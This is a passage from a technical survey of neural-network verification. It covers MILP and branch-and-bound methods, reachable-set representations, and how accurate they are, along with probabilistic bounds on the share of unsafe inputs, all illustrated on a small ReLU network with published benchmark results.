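| CROWN | certified bound | 42.73 | 0.002 |
| α-CROWN | certified bound | 35.53 | 0.11 |
| E-Globe's nonlinear solver | value at an actual input | 0.43 | 1.36 |

A MILP solver took 161 seconds on average. The nonlinear solver and α-CROWN approach f* from opposite sides, so the nonlinear solver can't replace α-CROWN even though its values in the table are closer to f*. Almost the entire gap between the two came from the looseness of α-CROWN's certified bound. Li and colleagues also found that within branch and bound, the gap narrowed mainly because β-CROWN's bounds improved, while the nonlinear solver came close to f* early on.

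A fairer comparison is with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that follows the gradient in small steps and stays within the permitted inputs. On 100 CIFAR10 images with changes of up to 0.03, PGD's values differed from f* by 0.204 on average, compared with 0.003 for the nonlinear solver. The paper reports a valid bound from PGD for only 42 of the images because it counts an attack as failed when it finds no counterexample. That criterion is too strict, since every input PGD evaluates gives a valid bound on f*.

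E-Globe stops when the two bounds are within a chosen ε and returns a certified margin. It can also stop as soon as the sign of f* is clear, so a user who wants the margin has to turn this option off. If it reaches its step limit first, it returns whatever gap remains, so Li and colleagues class it as incomplete. They report that it was two to three orders of magnitude faster than MILP-based verification, depending on ε. They tested this dependence on a single difficult image, with ε ranging from 0.01 to 1, and the speed-up grew with ε. A tolerance of 1 is useful only if the margin is much larger than 1.

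The printed algorithm has an error in one line that an implementation needs to correct. After a split, it updates the certified bound on f* with the better of the two new bounds, but a valid bound has to cover every case still open. In the small network, the algorithm would report an upper bound of 2 on y after the first split, even though the other case still had a bound of 3.

### SART: fewer 0-or-1 variables

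Xu and colleagues found that many unstable neurons in the last hidden layer do not need their own 0-or-1 variable in the MILP. If the program maximises a score in which a neuron's output h has a negative weight, maximising the score makes h as small as the constraints allow. The constraints h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z then suffice, because the smallest h that satisfies both is exactly ReLU(z). Only unstable neurons with positive weights in this layer need a 0-or-1 variable. If the program minimises the score instead, only those with negative weights need one.

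In the small network both weights are +1, so finding the maximum still takes two such variables, but finding the minimum takes none. If the second weight were −1, each problem would take one. Each neuron needs a variable in only one of the two problems, so computing both ends of an output's range takes half as many variables in total. The harder problem has the fewest variables when positive and negative weights are equally common. With 20 unstable neurons, an even split leaves at most 2^10 combinations in each problem, while 20 positive weights leave up to 2^20 for the maximum.

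The saving doesn't extend directly to earlier layers, because a neuron there can raise the score through one path and lower it through another. Xu and colleagues' verifier, LayerABS, therefore tightens bounds layer by layer, treating each layer in turn as the output layer so that the saving applies to the layer just before it. The tighter bounds make some later neurons stable, which removes their variables.

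Xu and colleagues report that the new encoding alone reduced verification time by up to 34.4 per cent compared with a standard MILP. The full verifier achieved larger gains:

| Compared with | Reduction in timeout rate | Reduction in time |
|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify | up to 22% | up to 58.3% |
| Marabou | up to 53% | up to 74.5% |
| β-CROWN | up to 40% | up to 66.7% |

These are the best results across several benchmarks, so typical gains are smaller. They also measure how quickly the verifier checks robustness, which only requires proving that the margin is positive, rather than how quickly it finds the margin's size.

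Xu and colleagues also claim that, if P ≠ NP, no complete method can use fewer variables in the earlier layers. That seems stronger than the assumption supports. P ≠ NP implies that no method can be fast on every network, but halving the number of variables would still leave exponentially many cases, so it would not contradict the assumption. Some networks do need fewer variables. For example, the inequality that links the small network's two neurons is enough to prove, without any 0-or-1 variables, that y never exceeds 2.

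## How accurate is a computed reachable set?

The worst-case violation v* comes from a single output. Many reachability tools instead compute a set that contains every output. This is useful when engineers have not yet specified the unsafe set, or when the outputs feed back into a system and determine which states it can reach one step later. The computed set can be close to the exact set of outputs in some directions and far from it in others, so its accuracy depends on how one measures it.

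### How a set passes through a layer

The two-output version of the small network shows what happens. Its outputs are y1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and y2 = ReLU(x1 − x2). The affine part of the layer, which multiplies by weights and adds biases, turns the square of permitted inputs into a diamond with corners (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). The ReLU then treats each quadrant of the diamond differently:

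- Where both values are positive, it changes nothing, which leaves the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2).
- Where only one value is positive, it flattens the quadrant onto an axis, giving a line from 0 to 2.
- Where both are negative, it sends everything to (0, 0).

Here the pieces fit together into a single triangle. If we subtract 1 from the second neuron's input, the reachable set becomes a smaller triangle, with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), plus a line segment from (1, 0) to (2, 0). This set isn't convex, because it contains (0, 1) and (2, 0) but not the point halfway between them.

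An exact method therefore carries the pieces separately into the next layer, where each can split again. Kopetzki and Günnemann (2020), in *Reachable Sets of Classifiers and Regression Models*, note that a set in D dimensions can spread over 2^D quadrants in a single layer. They ran an existing exact tool on a network with one hidden layer of four neurons. The tool took about 15 milliseconds when each input could vary by up to 0.01, but had not finished after three days when each could vary by up to 0.02.

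The number of pieces can't explain that failure, because four neurons have at most 16 combinations of active and inactive states. Kopetzki and Günnemann suspect the cause is that the tool stores sets as lists of linear inequalities. Even an affine layer can then be hard to process. If it reduces the number of dimensions, the tool has to eliminate variables from the list, and *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes* notes that standard methods for this typically take doubly exponential time.

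### Boxes, zonotopes, star sets and hybrid zonotopes

A box stores one range per output. Most affine layers turn a box into some other shape, so the method encloses that shape in a new box. The smallest box around the diamond has an area of 16, twice the diamond's area.

A zonotope, the shape that ZoPE uses, has a centre and a list of directions with multipliers between −1 and 1. An affine layer maps the centre and each direction separately, so the result is exact. But the ReLU forces an approximation, because a zonotope is always symmetric about its centre and the triangle isn't.

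A star set adds linear constraints on the multipliers. Adding z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≥ 0 to the diamond, for example, gives exactly the piece in the positive quadrant. A star set can describe any bounded convex polytope, so an exact method can store every piece as a star. A faster method can use one star for the whole layer, with a triangle relaxation for each unstable neuron. (A variant, the probabilistic star, adds a probability distribution over the multipliers.)

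A hybrid zonotope also has constraints, and some of its multipliers must be exactly −1 or 1. Each of these multipliers has two possible values, so a hybrid zonotope with n of them can contain up to 2^n convex pieces. One such multiplier per unstable neuron is enough to represent a ReLU network exactly.

| Representation | What it can describe exactly | Finding the largest aᵀy |
|---|---|---|
| Box | separate ranges | a short sum |
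| Zonotope | the image of a box under any affine layer | a sum over all directions |
| Star set | any bounded convex polytope | a linear program |
| Hybrid zonotope | a union of such polytopes | a MILP |

The hybrid zonotope keeps the description small, but finding the largest output still requires solving a MILP, with the zonotope's switches as 0-or-1 variables. Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025) write in *Out of the Shadows* that star sets and hybrid zonotopes can enclose outputs more tightly than simpler shapes but take too much computation for large networks. Their comparison of verifiers on competition problems is consistent with this. The tool nnenum, which uses star sets, solved all but one of 186 ACAS Xu problems but only 14 per cent of a set of image-classification problems with many inputs. Their own zonotope tool solved 81 per cent of that image-classification set.

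### Measuring the error

The Hausdorff distance between two sets is the furthest that any point of either set lies from the other set:

d_H(A, B) = max( max over a in A of dist(a, B), max over b in B of dist(b, A) ).

If the computed set contains the true one, the second term is zero, and the distance shows how far the computed set sticks out. The other common measure divides the computed set's volume, or its area when there are two outputs, by that of the true set. The two measures can disagree, as they do for the small network:

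| Computed set | Area | Area ratio | Hausdorff distance | Bound on y1 + y2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact (several stars, or one hybrid zonotope) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| One star, triangle relaxations | 3.5 | 1.75 | 0.71 | 3 |
| Zonotope | 7 | 3.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Box | 4 | 2 | 1.41 | 4 |

The box has a smaller area than the zonotope, which extends down to −1 in each output although a ReLU never produces a negative value. But if outputs with y1 + y2 ≥ 3.5 are unsafe, the zonotope is enough to prove the network safe and the box isn't, since the zonotope's extra area lies on the side away from the unsafe set.

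The Hausdorff distance is more useful for safety than area because it limits the error for every linear requirement at once. If a computed set sticks out of the true set by at most h, its upper bound on v* is at most h too high, provided the score is normalised. Area gives no such limit, because a long, thin spike adds almost nothing to the area but can still reach far into an unsafe set. Area also fails as a measure when the true set is flat and so has zero area.

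Both measures require the true set, which is usually unknown, so researchers often replace it with the convex hull of many sampled outputs, which is the smallest convex set that contains them. *A Simple and Efficient Sampling-based Algorithm for General Reachability Analysis* (Lew, Janson and colleagues, 2021) used a million samples as the "ground truth" for a system with two state variables. With so few dimensions, the error from using a million samples is small.

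The reference gets worse with more inputs, because random samples rarely land near the corners of a box. For example, a network that adds ten inputs, each between −1 and 1, has outputs from −10 to 10, but the largest output in a million uniformly random runs is typically about 7.8. Measured against those samples, the exact answer would appear to be 28 per cent too wide. The hull can also be too large. For the triangle with the line sticking out, the hull has an area of 1 while the true set has an area of 0.5, so a computed set with twice the true area would get a perfect score.

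### Mismatched shape and loose propagation

Separating shape mismatch error from propagation error helps show what would improve each set in the table. The box [0, 2] × [0, 2] is the smallest box around the triangle, so all of its error is shape mismatch, and a better relaxation wouldn't help. A star can match the triangle exactly, so all of the single star's error comes from propagation. The zonotope has both kinds of error. No zonotope can match the triangle, but the box is also a zonotope, so a smaller zonotope, with an area of 4, was available.

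*Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes* treats the two errors separately. It reduces the mismatch by choosing the directions of a polytope's sides from the network's weights. If the rows of a matrix C give the directions of the input set's sides and W is a layer's weight matrix, the new directions are the rows of CW†, where W† is the pseudo-inverse of W. The method also adds the constraints y_i ≥ 0 for each ReLU, since the ReLU may cut the set off at zero. It then removes sides that point in nearly the same direction as others. It reduces the propagation error by using branch and bound to find how far the true set extends in each remaining direction.

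For the small network, the square's sides give upper and lower bounds on y1 + y2 and y1 − y2, and the ReLUs add y1 ≥ 0 and y2 ≥ 0. Branch and bound gives y1 + y2 ≤ 2, which together with the two ReLU constraints defines exactly the triangle.

However, the rule does not use the biases. When we subtract 1 from the second neuron's input, the rule gives the same directions, and the resulting polytope has an area of 1.75. The convex hull of the true set has an area of 1, and branch and bound cannot remove this mismatch of 0.75.

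More sides also mean more optimisation problems. In a test on a drone model with six state variables, the method solved 426 problems in 214 seconds, while a tool with fixed directions took 19 seconds. The plots show clearly tighter sets for the paper's method, but the paper gives no Hausdorff distances or volume ratios.

### Bracketing the set from inside and outside

An outer set alone doesn't show how much of its size is error, so Kopetzki and Günnemann also compute an inner set, which contains only outputs that the network can produce. The true set lies between the two, so v* is at least the highest violation score in the inner set and at most the highest score in the outer set.

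The outer and inner sets start from the same zonotope. At each ReLU layer, the method builds a separate zonotope for each quadrant by scaling the original directions by factors between 0 and 1. For the outer set, a formula shrinks each direction as far as it can while still covering the part of the set in that quadrant. For the inner set, a linear program makes the factors as large as possible while keeping the zonotope within that part. The user can cap the number of pieces, in which case the outer method merges small pieces and the inner method drops them, so both results stay valid.

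Working through these rules by hand for the small network gives an outer set that is the entire diamond, with an area of 8, because the formula can't shrink either direction in the positive quadrant. The inner set consists of the triangle's three sides and has no area. The two sets are useless for bracketing the area, but the largest y1 + y2 is 2 in both, so 2 is the exact maximum. With the limit at 2.5, this gives v* = −0.5 with no gap.

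In experiments on small classifiers, the inner sets found about as many errors as projected gradient descent when every input could vary by the same amount, and slightly more when each input had its own range. The inner and outer sets both did better than the methods they were compared with when the inputs varied together, as when an entire image gets brighter, because a zonotope can describe such a change directly.

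### Splitting to a chosen accuracy

*ReachLipBnB* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2022) lets the user choose the accuracy in advance. For a direction c, it searches for the largest and smallest values of cᵀf(x). Like DeepGO, the method uses a Lipschitz constant L, but it computes a proven value of L with a semidefinite program instead of estimating it from samples. It does this once per direction and reuses L for every smaller box.

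If a box of inputs has diameter D (the distance between opposite corners), no input in it is further than D/2 from the centre. So one run of the network at the centre gives

cᵀf(x) ≤ cᵀf(centre) + L·D/2 for every x in the box.

Like ZoPE, the method then keeps splitting the most promising boxes. Once a box's diameter is at most 2ε/L, its bound is within ε of an output the network produces, so the search is guaranteed to reach the chosen tolerance ε.

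For y1 + y2 in the small network, L = 2. The full square has a diameter of 2.83 and its centre gives 0, so the first bound is 2.83, slightly better than the triangle relaxation's 3. Reaching ε = 0.01 may require boxes with a diameter of 0.01. Filling the square would take 80,000 such boxes, but the search can discard most regions away from the edge x1 = 1 before splitting them into small boxes.

Entesari and colleagues measured the effect of ε on a controlled system with two state variables over five time steps. They also trained a second network to have a smaller Lipschitz constant.

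| ε | Branches | Time (s) | Branches, smaller L | Time, smaller L (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,100 | 0.99 | 200 | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 4,300 | 1.20 | 1,500 | 1.06 |
| 0.001 | 8,800 | 1.52 | 2,900 | 1.23 |

Making the result a hundred times more accurate took only about 50% more time, but splitting inputs gets much harder in higher dimensions. In the adaptive-polytope tests, ReachLipBnB with ε = 0.001 took 2,170 seconds on the drone model, which has six state variables.

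The tolerance also applies only in the directions the method examines. Suppose the true set is a disc of radius 1. Even exact limits in four evenly spaced directions give a square whose corners extend 0.41 beyond the disc. With 60 directions, as in one of the paper's tests on a robot arm, the corners would extend only 0.0014 beyond it. In a control loop, each step starts from the previous computed set, which already contains some error.

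### What a padded hull of samples guarantees

Lew and colleagues take a much simpler approach. They run the network on M random inputs, take the convex hull of the outputs and pad it by a distance ε in every direction. The method's guarantee requires a known Lipschitz constant L.

The proof covers the boundary of the input set with N small balls of radius ε/(2L). If each random input has a probability of at least p of landing within that radius of any given boundary point, then the probability that some ball contains no sample is at most

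δ = N(1 − p)^M.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every boundary input lies within ε/L of a sample, so its output lies within ε of a sampled output. The unpadded hull is then within a Hausdorff distance of ε from the convex hull of the true set, and the padded hull contains every reachable output. In one of the paper's examples, 1,400 boundary samples are enough to make this probability at least 0.9999 with two inputs, L = 1 and ε = 0.02.

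For the small network with two outputs, L is √2. With ε = 0.1, a set of 116 balls covers the square's boundary, and a random boundary point has a probability of about 0.0088 of landing close enough to any given ball. About 1,600 samples then bring δ below 0.0001.

The steep corner that PT-LiRPA's random samples would miss raises L to about 1,400, and the same calculation then requires about 2.4 million samples. Unlike PT-LiRPA's statement about the share of inputs that break a bound, this guarantee also limits how far any output can lie outside the set. But, as with DeepGO, it holds only if L is large enough.

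The theorem also assumes that the boundary of the reachable set comes from the boundary of the input set. This holds for the small network but not for y = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) with x between −1 and 1. The boundary inputs −1 and 1 both give 0, while x = 0 gives the largest output, 1. For such a network the samples must cover the interior too, and the number of balls needed grows quickly with the input dimension. The guarantee also covers only the convex hull, which fills in any gaps or dents in the true set.

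### When the tightest set is the wrong one

Anderson and Sojoudi (2020), in *Data-Driven Assessment of Deep Neural Networks with Random Input Uncertainty*, argue that a good estimate of the output set may be poorly suited to proving safety. Their example is a network that applies a ReLU to each of its two inputs. The inputs fill a diamond centred on (1, 0), and the outputs fill the upper half of that diamond, a triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 1). Outputs are unsafe if their second coordinate, y2, is below −0.5. Since y2 is never negative, the network is safe with a margin of 0.5.

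Suppose a method encloses the outputs in a disc. The smallest disc around the triangle has centre (1, 0) and radius 1. It reaches down to y2 = −1, so the method can't prove the network safe. A larger disc with a higher centre curves less at the bottom, so it stays closer to the triangle's flat side.

Anderson and Sojoudi choose the disc by maximising the safety of its worst point minus a penalty on its size, λ·r², where r is the radius. With λ = 0.1, the value they use, the best disc around the full triangle has a radius of about 1.55 and reaches down only to −0.37. Its area is more than twice that of the smallest disc, yet it proves the network safe. (Their own discs enclose sampled outputs, so their guarantee holds only with high probability and for most inputs.)

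The conflict depends on the shape used. A polytope with a flat side along y2 = 0 would be both tighter and better for proving safety. Even with curved shapes, the conflict can be mild. Another of the paper's experiments fitted ellipses to the outputs of a larger network. The guaranteed safety level was 42.72 with no penalty on size and 42.48 with the heaviest penalty, although the heavily penalized ellipse was far smaller. The paper's argument is strongest when the shape fits badly and the unsafe set is close.

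To check a single linear limit, we need only the output furthest in one direction, so we don't need to compute the whole set. But we can reuse the whole set to check other limits. The small network's outputs fill a triangle, so we can check any linear limit at the triangle's three corners without analysing the network again. For example, if a designer later requires y1 + 3·y2 ≤ 5, the largest value of y1 + 3·y2 is 6, at the corner (0, 2), so the worst violation is 1 before normalising.

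Kopetzki and Günnemann's method computes a set without information about the classes, so the same set can be used to compare each pair of classes separately. The same kind of sum that ZoPE uses gives the smallest lead of one class over another almost instantly. They applied this to a breast tissue classifier with six classes. Three of the classes were easily confused with each other, which the data's creators consider a minor problem. The carcinoma class was robust against all the others, which is the crucial distinction. A single robustness result for the whole classifier would not have shown this difference.

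When a computed set is reused for a new limit, the bound is only as good as the set's accuracy in that limit's direction. An enclosure tuned to one unsafe set, like the disc of radius 1.55, may be very loose for another. A small Hausdorff distance is therefore a good aim when new limits are expected, but optimising directly for a single fixed limit can usually give a better bound.

### Using the unsafe set to shrink the input set

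Koller and colleagues use the unsafe set during the computation. As a zonotope passes through the network, each layer changes its directions and adds new ones for approximation errors, but the multipliers that describe the input still appear in the output. The method can therefore translate a condition on the outputs into a condition on the inputs and discard every input it has already proved safe. The smaller input set tightens the relaxations in the next pass.

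In the small network with one output, suppose y ≥ 2.5 is unsafe. The zonotope for the full square gives

y = x1 + e, with e between 0 and 2,

where e covers the errors of the two relaxations. An output of 2.5 is then possible only if x1 ≥ 0.5, so the method discards the left three quarters of the square. On the remaining strip, each neuron's input lies between −0.5 and 2 instead of −2 and 2, and the second pass gives

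y = 1.6·x1 + e, with e between 0 and 0.8.

This is at most 2.4, so the network is safe. The proof took two passes and no splitting, whereas the earlier branch-and-bound search computed five bounds for the same limit.

For harder problems, Koller and colleagues combine the refinement with branch and bound. On the ACAS Xu problems, the refinement reduced the average number of subproblems from 1,611 to 652 and the longest verification time from 32.5 to 15.1 seconds, even though each step took longer. On a set of sentence-classification problems, it raised the share solved from 81 to 89 per cent, but the best competing tool, α,β-CROWN, solved all of them.

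The refined set no longer contains all the outputs, as Koller and colleagues point out, so it can't be reused for another unsafe set. Its last bound also doesn't give the size of the margin. In the example, the bound of 2.4 applies only to the inputs in the strip, and the method has shown only that the discarded inputs give outputs below 2.5. To find the margin, one has to repeat the procedure with stricter limits. For the small network, a limit of 2.1 takes five passes and places the largest output between 2 and 2.1.

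## How much of the input set leads to unsafe outputs?

The unsafe share is the fraction of the input set, measured by area or volume, that leads to unsafe outputs. Neither a reachable set nor the worst-case violation v* gives this fraction. If some inputs are more likely than others, the inputs can be weighted by how likely they are, and the share becomes the probability of an unsafe output.

### Depth and extent

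With the limit at 1.5, v* for the small network is +0.5. To find the unsafe share, we can write the network's output as the largest of four values:

y = max(0, 2·x1, x1 + x2, x1 − x2).

An input is therefore unsafe if x1 ≥ 0.75 or x1 + |x2| ≥ 1.5. The inputs with x1 ≥ 0.75 form a strip 0.25 wide and 2 high, with an area of 1/2. The second condition adds two triangles outside the strip. One has corners (0.75, 0.75), (0.75, 1) and (0.5, 1) and an area of 1/32, and the other is its mirror image at the bottom of the square. The unsafe area is 1/2 + 2/32 = 9/16. The square has an area of 4, so exactly 9/64 of the inputs, or about 14 per cent, are unsafe.

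A violation can be deep but tiny, or shallow but widespread:

| Output | Limit | v* | Unsafe share |
|---|---|---|---|
| y (the small network) | 1.5 | +0.5 | 14% |
| y + 10,000·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.999) | 2.5 | +9.5 | 0.00001% |
| 2.51 − ReLU(x1 − 0.8) | 2.5 | +0.01 | 90.5% |

The output of the network in the second row spikes to 12 in one corner of the square, but only about one input in nine million is unsafe. The network in the third row exceeds the limit for most inputs, though never by more than 0.01.

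The steeper a network is, the smaller its unsafe region can be for a given depth. If the network has Lipschitz constant L, every permitted input within v*/L of the worst one is also unsafe. The small network has L = 2, so every permitted input within 0.25 of (1, 0) is unsafe, which means at least 2.4 per cent of the input set is unsafe. The spike can be deep and still cover only a tiny share of the input set only because it is so steep.

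A network can have unsafe outputs even when the unsafe share of its input set is zero. For example, if outputs of 2 or more are unsafe, the small network gives unsafe outputs along the whole edge x1 = 1, but the unsafe share is zero because an edge has no area.

### Counting unsafe inputs

Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, define the task as counting the input configurations that violate a safety property. They argue that a yes-or-no answer gives too little information for choosing between models, improving training, or shielding, which means overriding a network's unsafe decisions while it runs. Continuous inputs have infinitely many configurations, so the count is replaced by the share of the input set's volume that violates the property.

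Counting the unsafe inputs has been proved to be #P-complete. NP contains yes-or-no questions such as whether a puzzle has a solution, and #P contains the matching questions about how many solutions there are. For example, the 3-SAT network from Katz and colleagues' proof outputs the number of satisfied clauses, out of n. If each input must be 0 or 1 and an output of n counts as unsafe, the number of unsafe inputs is the number of solutions to the 3-SAT problem.

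Counting unsafe inputs is at least as hard as deciding whether any exist, since a count above zero means the network is unsafe. Counting can also be hard when deciding is easy. For example, a puzzle might have several lists of conditions and require a solution to satisfy every condition in at least one list. Finding a solution is trivial, but counting them all is #P-complete because one solution can satisfy several lists. Similarly, a verifier may find one unsafe input within seconds and still be far from computing the unsafe share of the input set.

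### Bounds from proved boxes

A verifier can enclose the share between guaranteed bounds without computing it exactly. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, start with the whole input box as undecided, so the unsafe probability lies between 0 and 1. They then repeat four steps:

1. Select the undecided boxes with the highest probability.
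2. Bound the violation score over each box with CROWN.
3. If the score is negative throughout a box, subtract the box's probability from the upper bound. If the score is positive throughout, add the box's probability to the lower bound.
4. Split the remaining boxes and return them to the list.

The gap between the bounds is always the probability of the undecided boxes. For the small network with the limit at 1.5, suppose we divide the square into equal boxes and know the exact output range for each:

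| Side of each box | Boxes | Proved unsafe | Undecided | Bounds on the unsafe share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 | 0 | 6 | 0 to 37.5% |
| 0.25 | 64 | 8 | 10 | 12.5% to 28.1% |
| 0.125 | 256 | 34 | 20 | 13.3% to 21.1% |
| 0.0625 | 1,024 | 140 | 40 | 13.7% to 17.6% |

On the finer grids, halving each box's sides doubles the number of undecided boxes, because they lie only along the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs. Each box has a quarter of the area, so the gap halves. Halving the gap this way takes about 16 times as many undecided boxes with five inputs, and about 256 times with nine. CROWN's looser ranges would leave more boxes undecided at every box size.

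Boetius and colleagues tested the method on the ACAS Xu property that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advisory. Reluplex had shown that nearly all the networks violate it, but not how often. For inputs spread evenly over the property's input set, the unsafe shares on three networks were:

| Network | Bounds after 10 s | Bounds after 1 hour | Exact share | Time for the exact share |
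|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-3 | 0.17% to 2.92% | 1.12% to 1.75% | 1.43% | 8 h 46 min |
| 4-9 | 0.00% to 3.31% | 0.08% to 0.29% | 0.15% | 12 h 21 min |
| 5-8 | 0.90% to 4.13% | 1.97% to 2.57% | 2.20% | 4 h 35 min |

The exact figures come from another tool, ProVe_SLR, whose developers ran it on a more powerful computer. Network 5-8 breaks the requirement about fifteen times as often as network 4-9, although both get the verdict "unsafe". Someone choosing between the two could see this difference from the one-hour bounds, but not from the ten-second bounds, which overlap.

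The method works for any input distribution, uniform or not, that has a formula for the probability that an input falls in a given box. This includes distributions over independent variables and over networks of dependent ones. For correlated Gaussian (bell-curve) inputs, the method adds a linear layer to the front of the neural network that turns independent variables into correlated ones.

In the paper's tests on predicting income from census data, the method's running time depended more on the number of inputs than on the number of neurons. The method finished in under 30 minutes with seven inputs but took more than an hour with eight, which allow 2.4 billion combinations. Widening a four-input network to 10,000 neurons barely changed the running time. However, the larger networks predicted no better than the small ones, so their decision boundaries may have been no more complicated.

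### Cutting along the boundary

Halving cuts a box at its midpoint, regardless of where the boundary of the unsafe region lies. In the small network, a single cut at x1 = 0.75 would separate the strip that makes up eight ninths of the unsafe region, but repeated halving needs three cuts to do the same. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses samples to choose where to cut.

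Their method takes the undecided box with the highest probability and runs the network on random inputs from it. If some outputs are safe and others unsafe, it mostly keeps samples with outputs close to the limit. It then fits a regression tree, which repeatedly divides data by a threshold on one variable. The method cuts the box at the tree's thresholds, and CROWN checks each resulting box. The paper calls a box with a known probability a "probabilistic hull". Only boxes that CROWN has decided count towards the bounds, so bad samples can't make the bounds false.

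On nine ACAS Xu networks with Gaussian inputs, the method left between 1.5 and 7.6 per cent of the probability undecided. ProbStar, an alternative described below, left between 4.6 and 12 per cent and took longer on every network. For network 2-2, the method's hulls gave bounds of 0.8 and 7.6 per cent on the unsafe probability, and ProbStar gave bounds of 2.0 and 10.7 per cent. ProbStar's lower bound is tighter here, so if both results are sound, the true value lies between 2.0 and 7.6 per cent.

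Li and colleagues also compared their method with a branch-and-bound baseline in the style of Boetius and colleagues. The baseline timed out after two hours on all nine networks. It always halved the longest side, whereas Boetius and colleagues got their best results by estimating which split would improve the bounds most. The comparison therefore shows that well-placed cuts work better than simple halving, but it doesn't test them against the best earlier method.

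A rocket-landing controller with nine inputs was much harder to analyse. One of its two requirements is that the network counteract a tilt to the right. Across two networks and two requirements, the method left between 8 and 65 per cent of the probability undecided, and a gap as wide as 65 percentage points makes even guaranteed bounds of little use. ProbStar left between 36 and 83 per cent undecided.

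### Preimages: deciding part of a box

The box methods can only classify a whole box as safe or unsafe, although the linear bounds they use are often enough to classify part of it. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses these partial results to approximate a preimage, the set of inputs that lead to a given set of outputs.

For the small network, suitable lower lines for the two neurons give y ≥ 2·x1, and the triangles' upper sides give y ≤ x1 + 2. With the limit at 1.5, every input with x1 ≥ 0.75 must be unsafe, and every input with x1 < −0.5 must be safe. The unsafe share is therefore between 12.5 and 75 per cent, even without splitting the square. A method that can only classify the whole square as safe or unsafe gives no information here.

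PREMAP repeats this in smaller and smaller regions and returns a union of non-overlapping polytopes. It adjusts the slopes of the lines to decide as much volume as possible, rather than improve the bound at the worst input. It can split inputs or neurons, and it splits neurons in its image experiments.

In quantitative verification tests, PREMAP searched for inputs that lead to the desired action and stopped once those it had found made up at least 90 per cent of the input set. This took 5.6 seconds and six polytopes for an aircraft collision-avoidance network, 12.1 seconds and 11 polytopes for a controller that balances a pole on a cart, and 429 seconds and 120 polytopes for a simulated lunar lander controller. The share of inputs that lead to an undesired action is therefore at most about 10 per cent in each case, but may be much smaller.

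In another test, every pixel of a handwritten digit could change by up to 0.04. The verifier α,β-CROWN ended without a verdict after 267 seconds. In three seconds, PREMAP covered what appeared to be the entire region with two polytopes of correctly classified inputs. Zhang and colleagues estimated this coverage by sampling, so a small uncovered part could still contain a misclassified input. When there are many inputs, calculating a polytope's exact volume takes far more computation than multiplying a box's side lengths.

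### Probabilistic stars

The methods so far divide the input set and check each part. A probabilistic star, or ProbStar, instead carries a probability distribution through the network. It is a star set whose multipliers follow a Gaussian distribution cut off at fixed limits. When an unstable neuron splits the star into an active and an inactive case, each case adds a constraint on the same multipliers. At the output, the unsafe set adds further constraints to each resulting star. The probability that the multipliers satisfy all of a star's constraints is the probability that the output falls in the unsafe part of that star. Adding these probabilities over all the stars gives the total probability of an unsafe output.

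The same method, applied to evenly spread inputs instead of Gaussian ones, gives a second way to calculate the share of inputs that lead to unsafe outputs in the small network. The case where both neurons are active contributes 7/64, the two cases where only one is active contribute 1/64 each, and the case where neither is active contributes nothing. The total is again 9/64.

Tran, Choi and colleagues, in *StarV*, describe a tool that can either follow every piece or drop those with a probability below a chosen threshold. Dropping pieces saves time, but the result becomes a pair of bounds. For ACAS Xu network 1-6 and the "clear of conflict" property above, the two modes gave:

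| Mode | Output pieces | Unsafe probability | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every piece | 376,352 | 0.0009% | 1,287 |
| Pieces below 0.001% dropped | 4,874 | 0.0004% to 5.4% | 228 |

The faster mode's upper bound is almost 6,000 times the exact result, because hundreds of thousands of negligible pieces can add up to a substantial total. Another tool, nnenum, found one unsafe input for this network in 1.6 seconds.

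On a different property, StarV found that network 1-7 gives an unsafe output for every input in the input set. Yes-or-no tools report "unsafe" for both networks. When a network breaks a requirement for every input in the set, it is worth checking whether the requirement was meant for that network.

Exact ProbStars work only with piecewise linear activations such as ReLU, while the hull method also works with tanh. A Gaussian distribution extends beyond any box. For network 1-6, about 1.3 per cent of the original Gaussian lies outside the input set, and StarV reports that the unsafe probability over all inputs could therefore be as high as 1.34 per cent, compared with the 0.0009 per cent computed inside the set.

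### Guaranteed bounds and sampling

The simplest way to estimate an unsafe share is to run the network on random inputs and count the unsafe outputs. With 10,000 random inputs, the estimate is within 2 percentage points of the true share with at least 99.9 per cent confidence, however many input variables or neurons the network has. No box method is nearly as precise for a network with hundreds of input variables.

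Random sampling estimates the unsafe share much better than it estimates v*. Ten million random inputs would miss the spike in the table above about one time in three. The estimated share would then be zero, which is too low by only 0.00001 percentage points, but the estimate of v* would be about −0.5 instead of +9.5.

The confidence level describes how often the procedure succeeds over repeated draws, so an unlucky sample can produce a false bound that goes unnoticed. Boetius and colleagues therefore prefer guaranteed bounds in high-risk applications. They compared their method with ε-ProVe, which uses sampling to compute an upper bound with 99.9 per cent confidence. On network 4-3, ε-ProVe's bound was 3.61 per cent after 65 seconds, while their guaranteed bound was already 2.92 per cent after ten. ε-ProVe did better on network 4-9, with a bound of 0.73 per cent after 20 seconds, compared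 with a guaranteed 1.55 per cent after a minute. The guaranteed bound was both tighter and faster in 13 of 36 cases, but guaranteed bounds often take longer to compute.

Sampling can also check an exact calculation. Tran and colleagues ran ten million random inputs through network 1-6 and report an unsafe probability of 0.00004 per cent, which corresponds to four unsafe outputs. Their exact result implies about 91. The difference is too large to be plausibly due to chance, and they do not explain it. The two calculations may have used different input distributions, or one of them may contain an error.

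### Worst case or probability?

Designers may prefer probabilities because a worst case may never occur. An input box allows every combination of values within its ranges, including some that are physically impossible, and v* may come from one of them. Gaussian noise has no largest value, so the worst case over all possible noise may not be finite. Li and colleagues give this as a reason for computing probabilities instead of output ranges.

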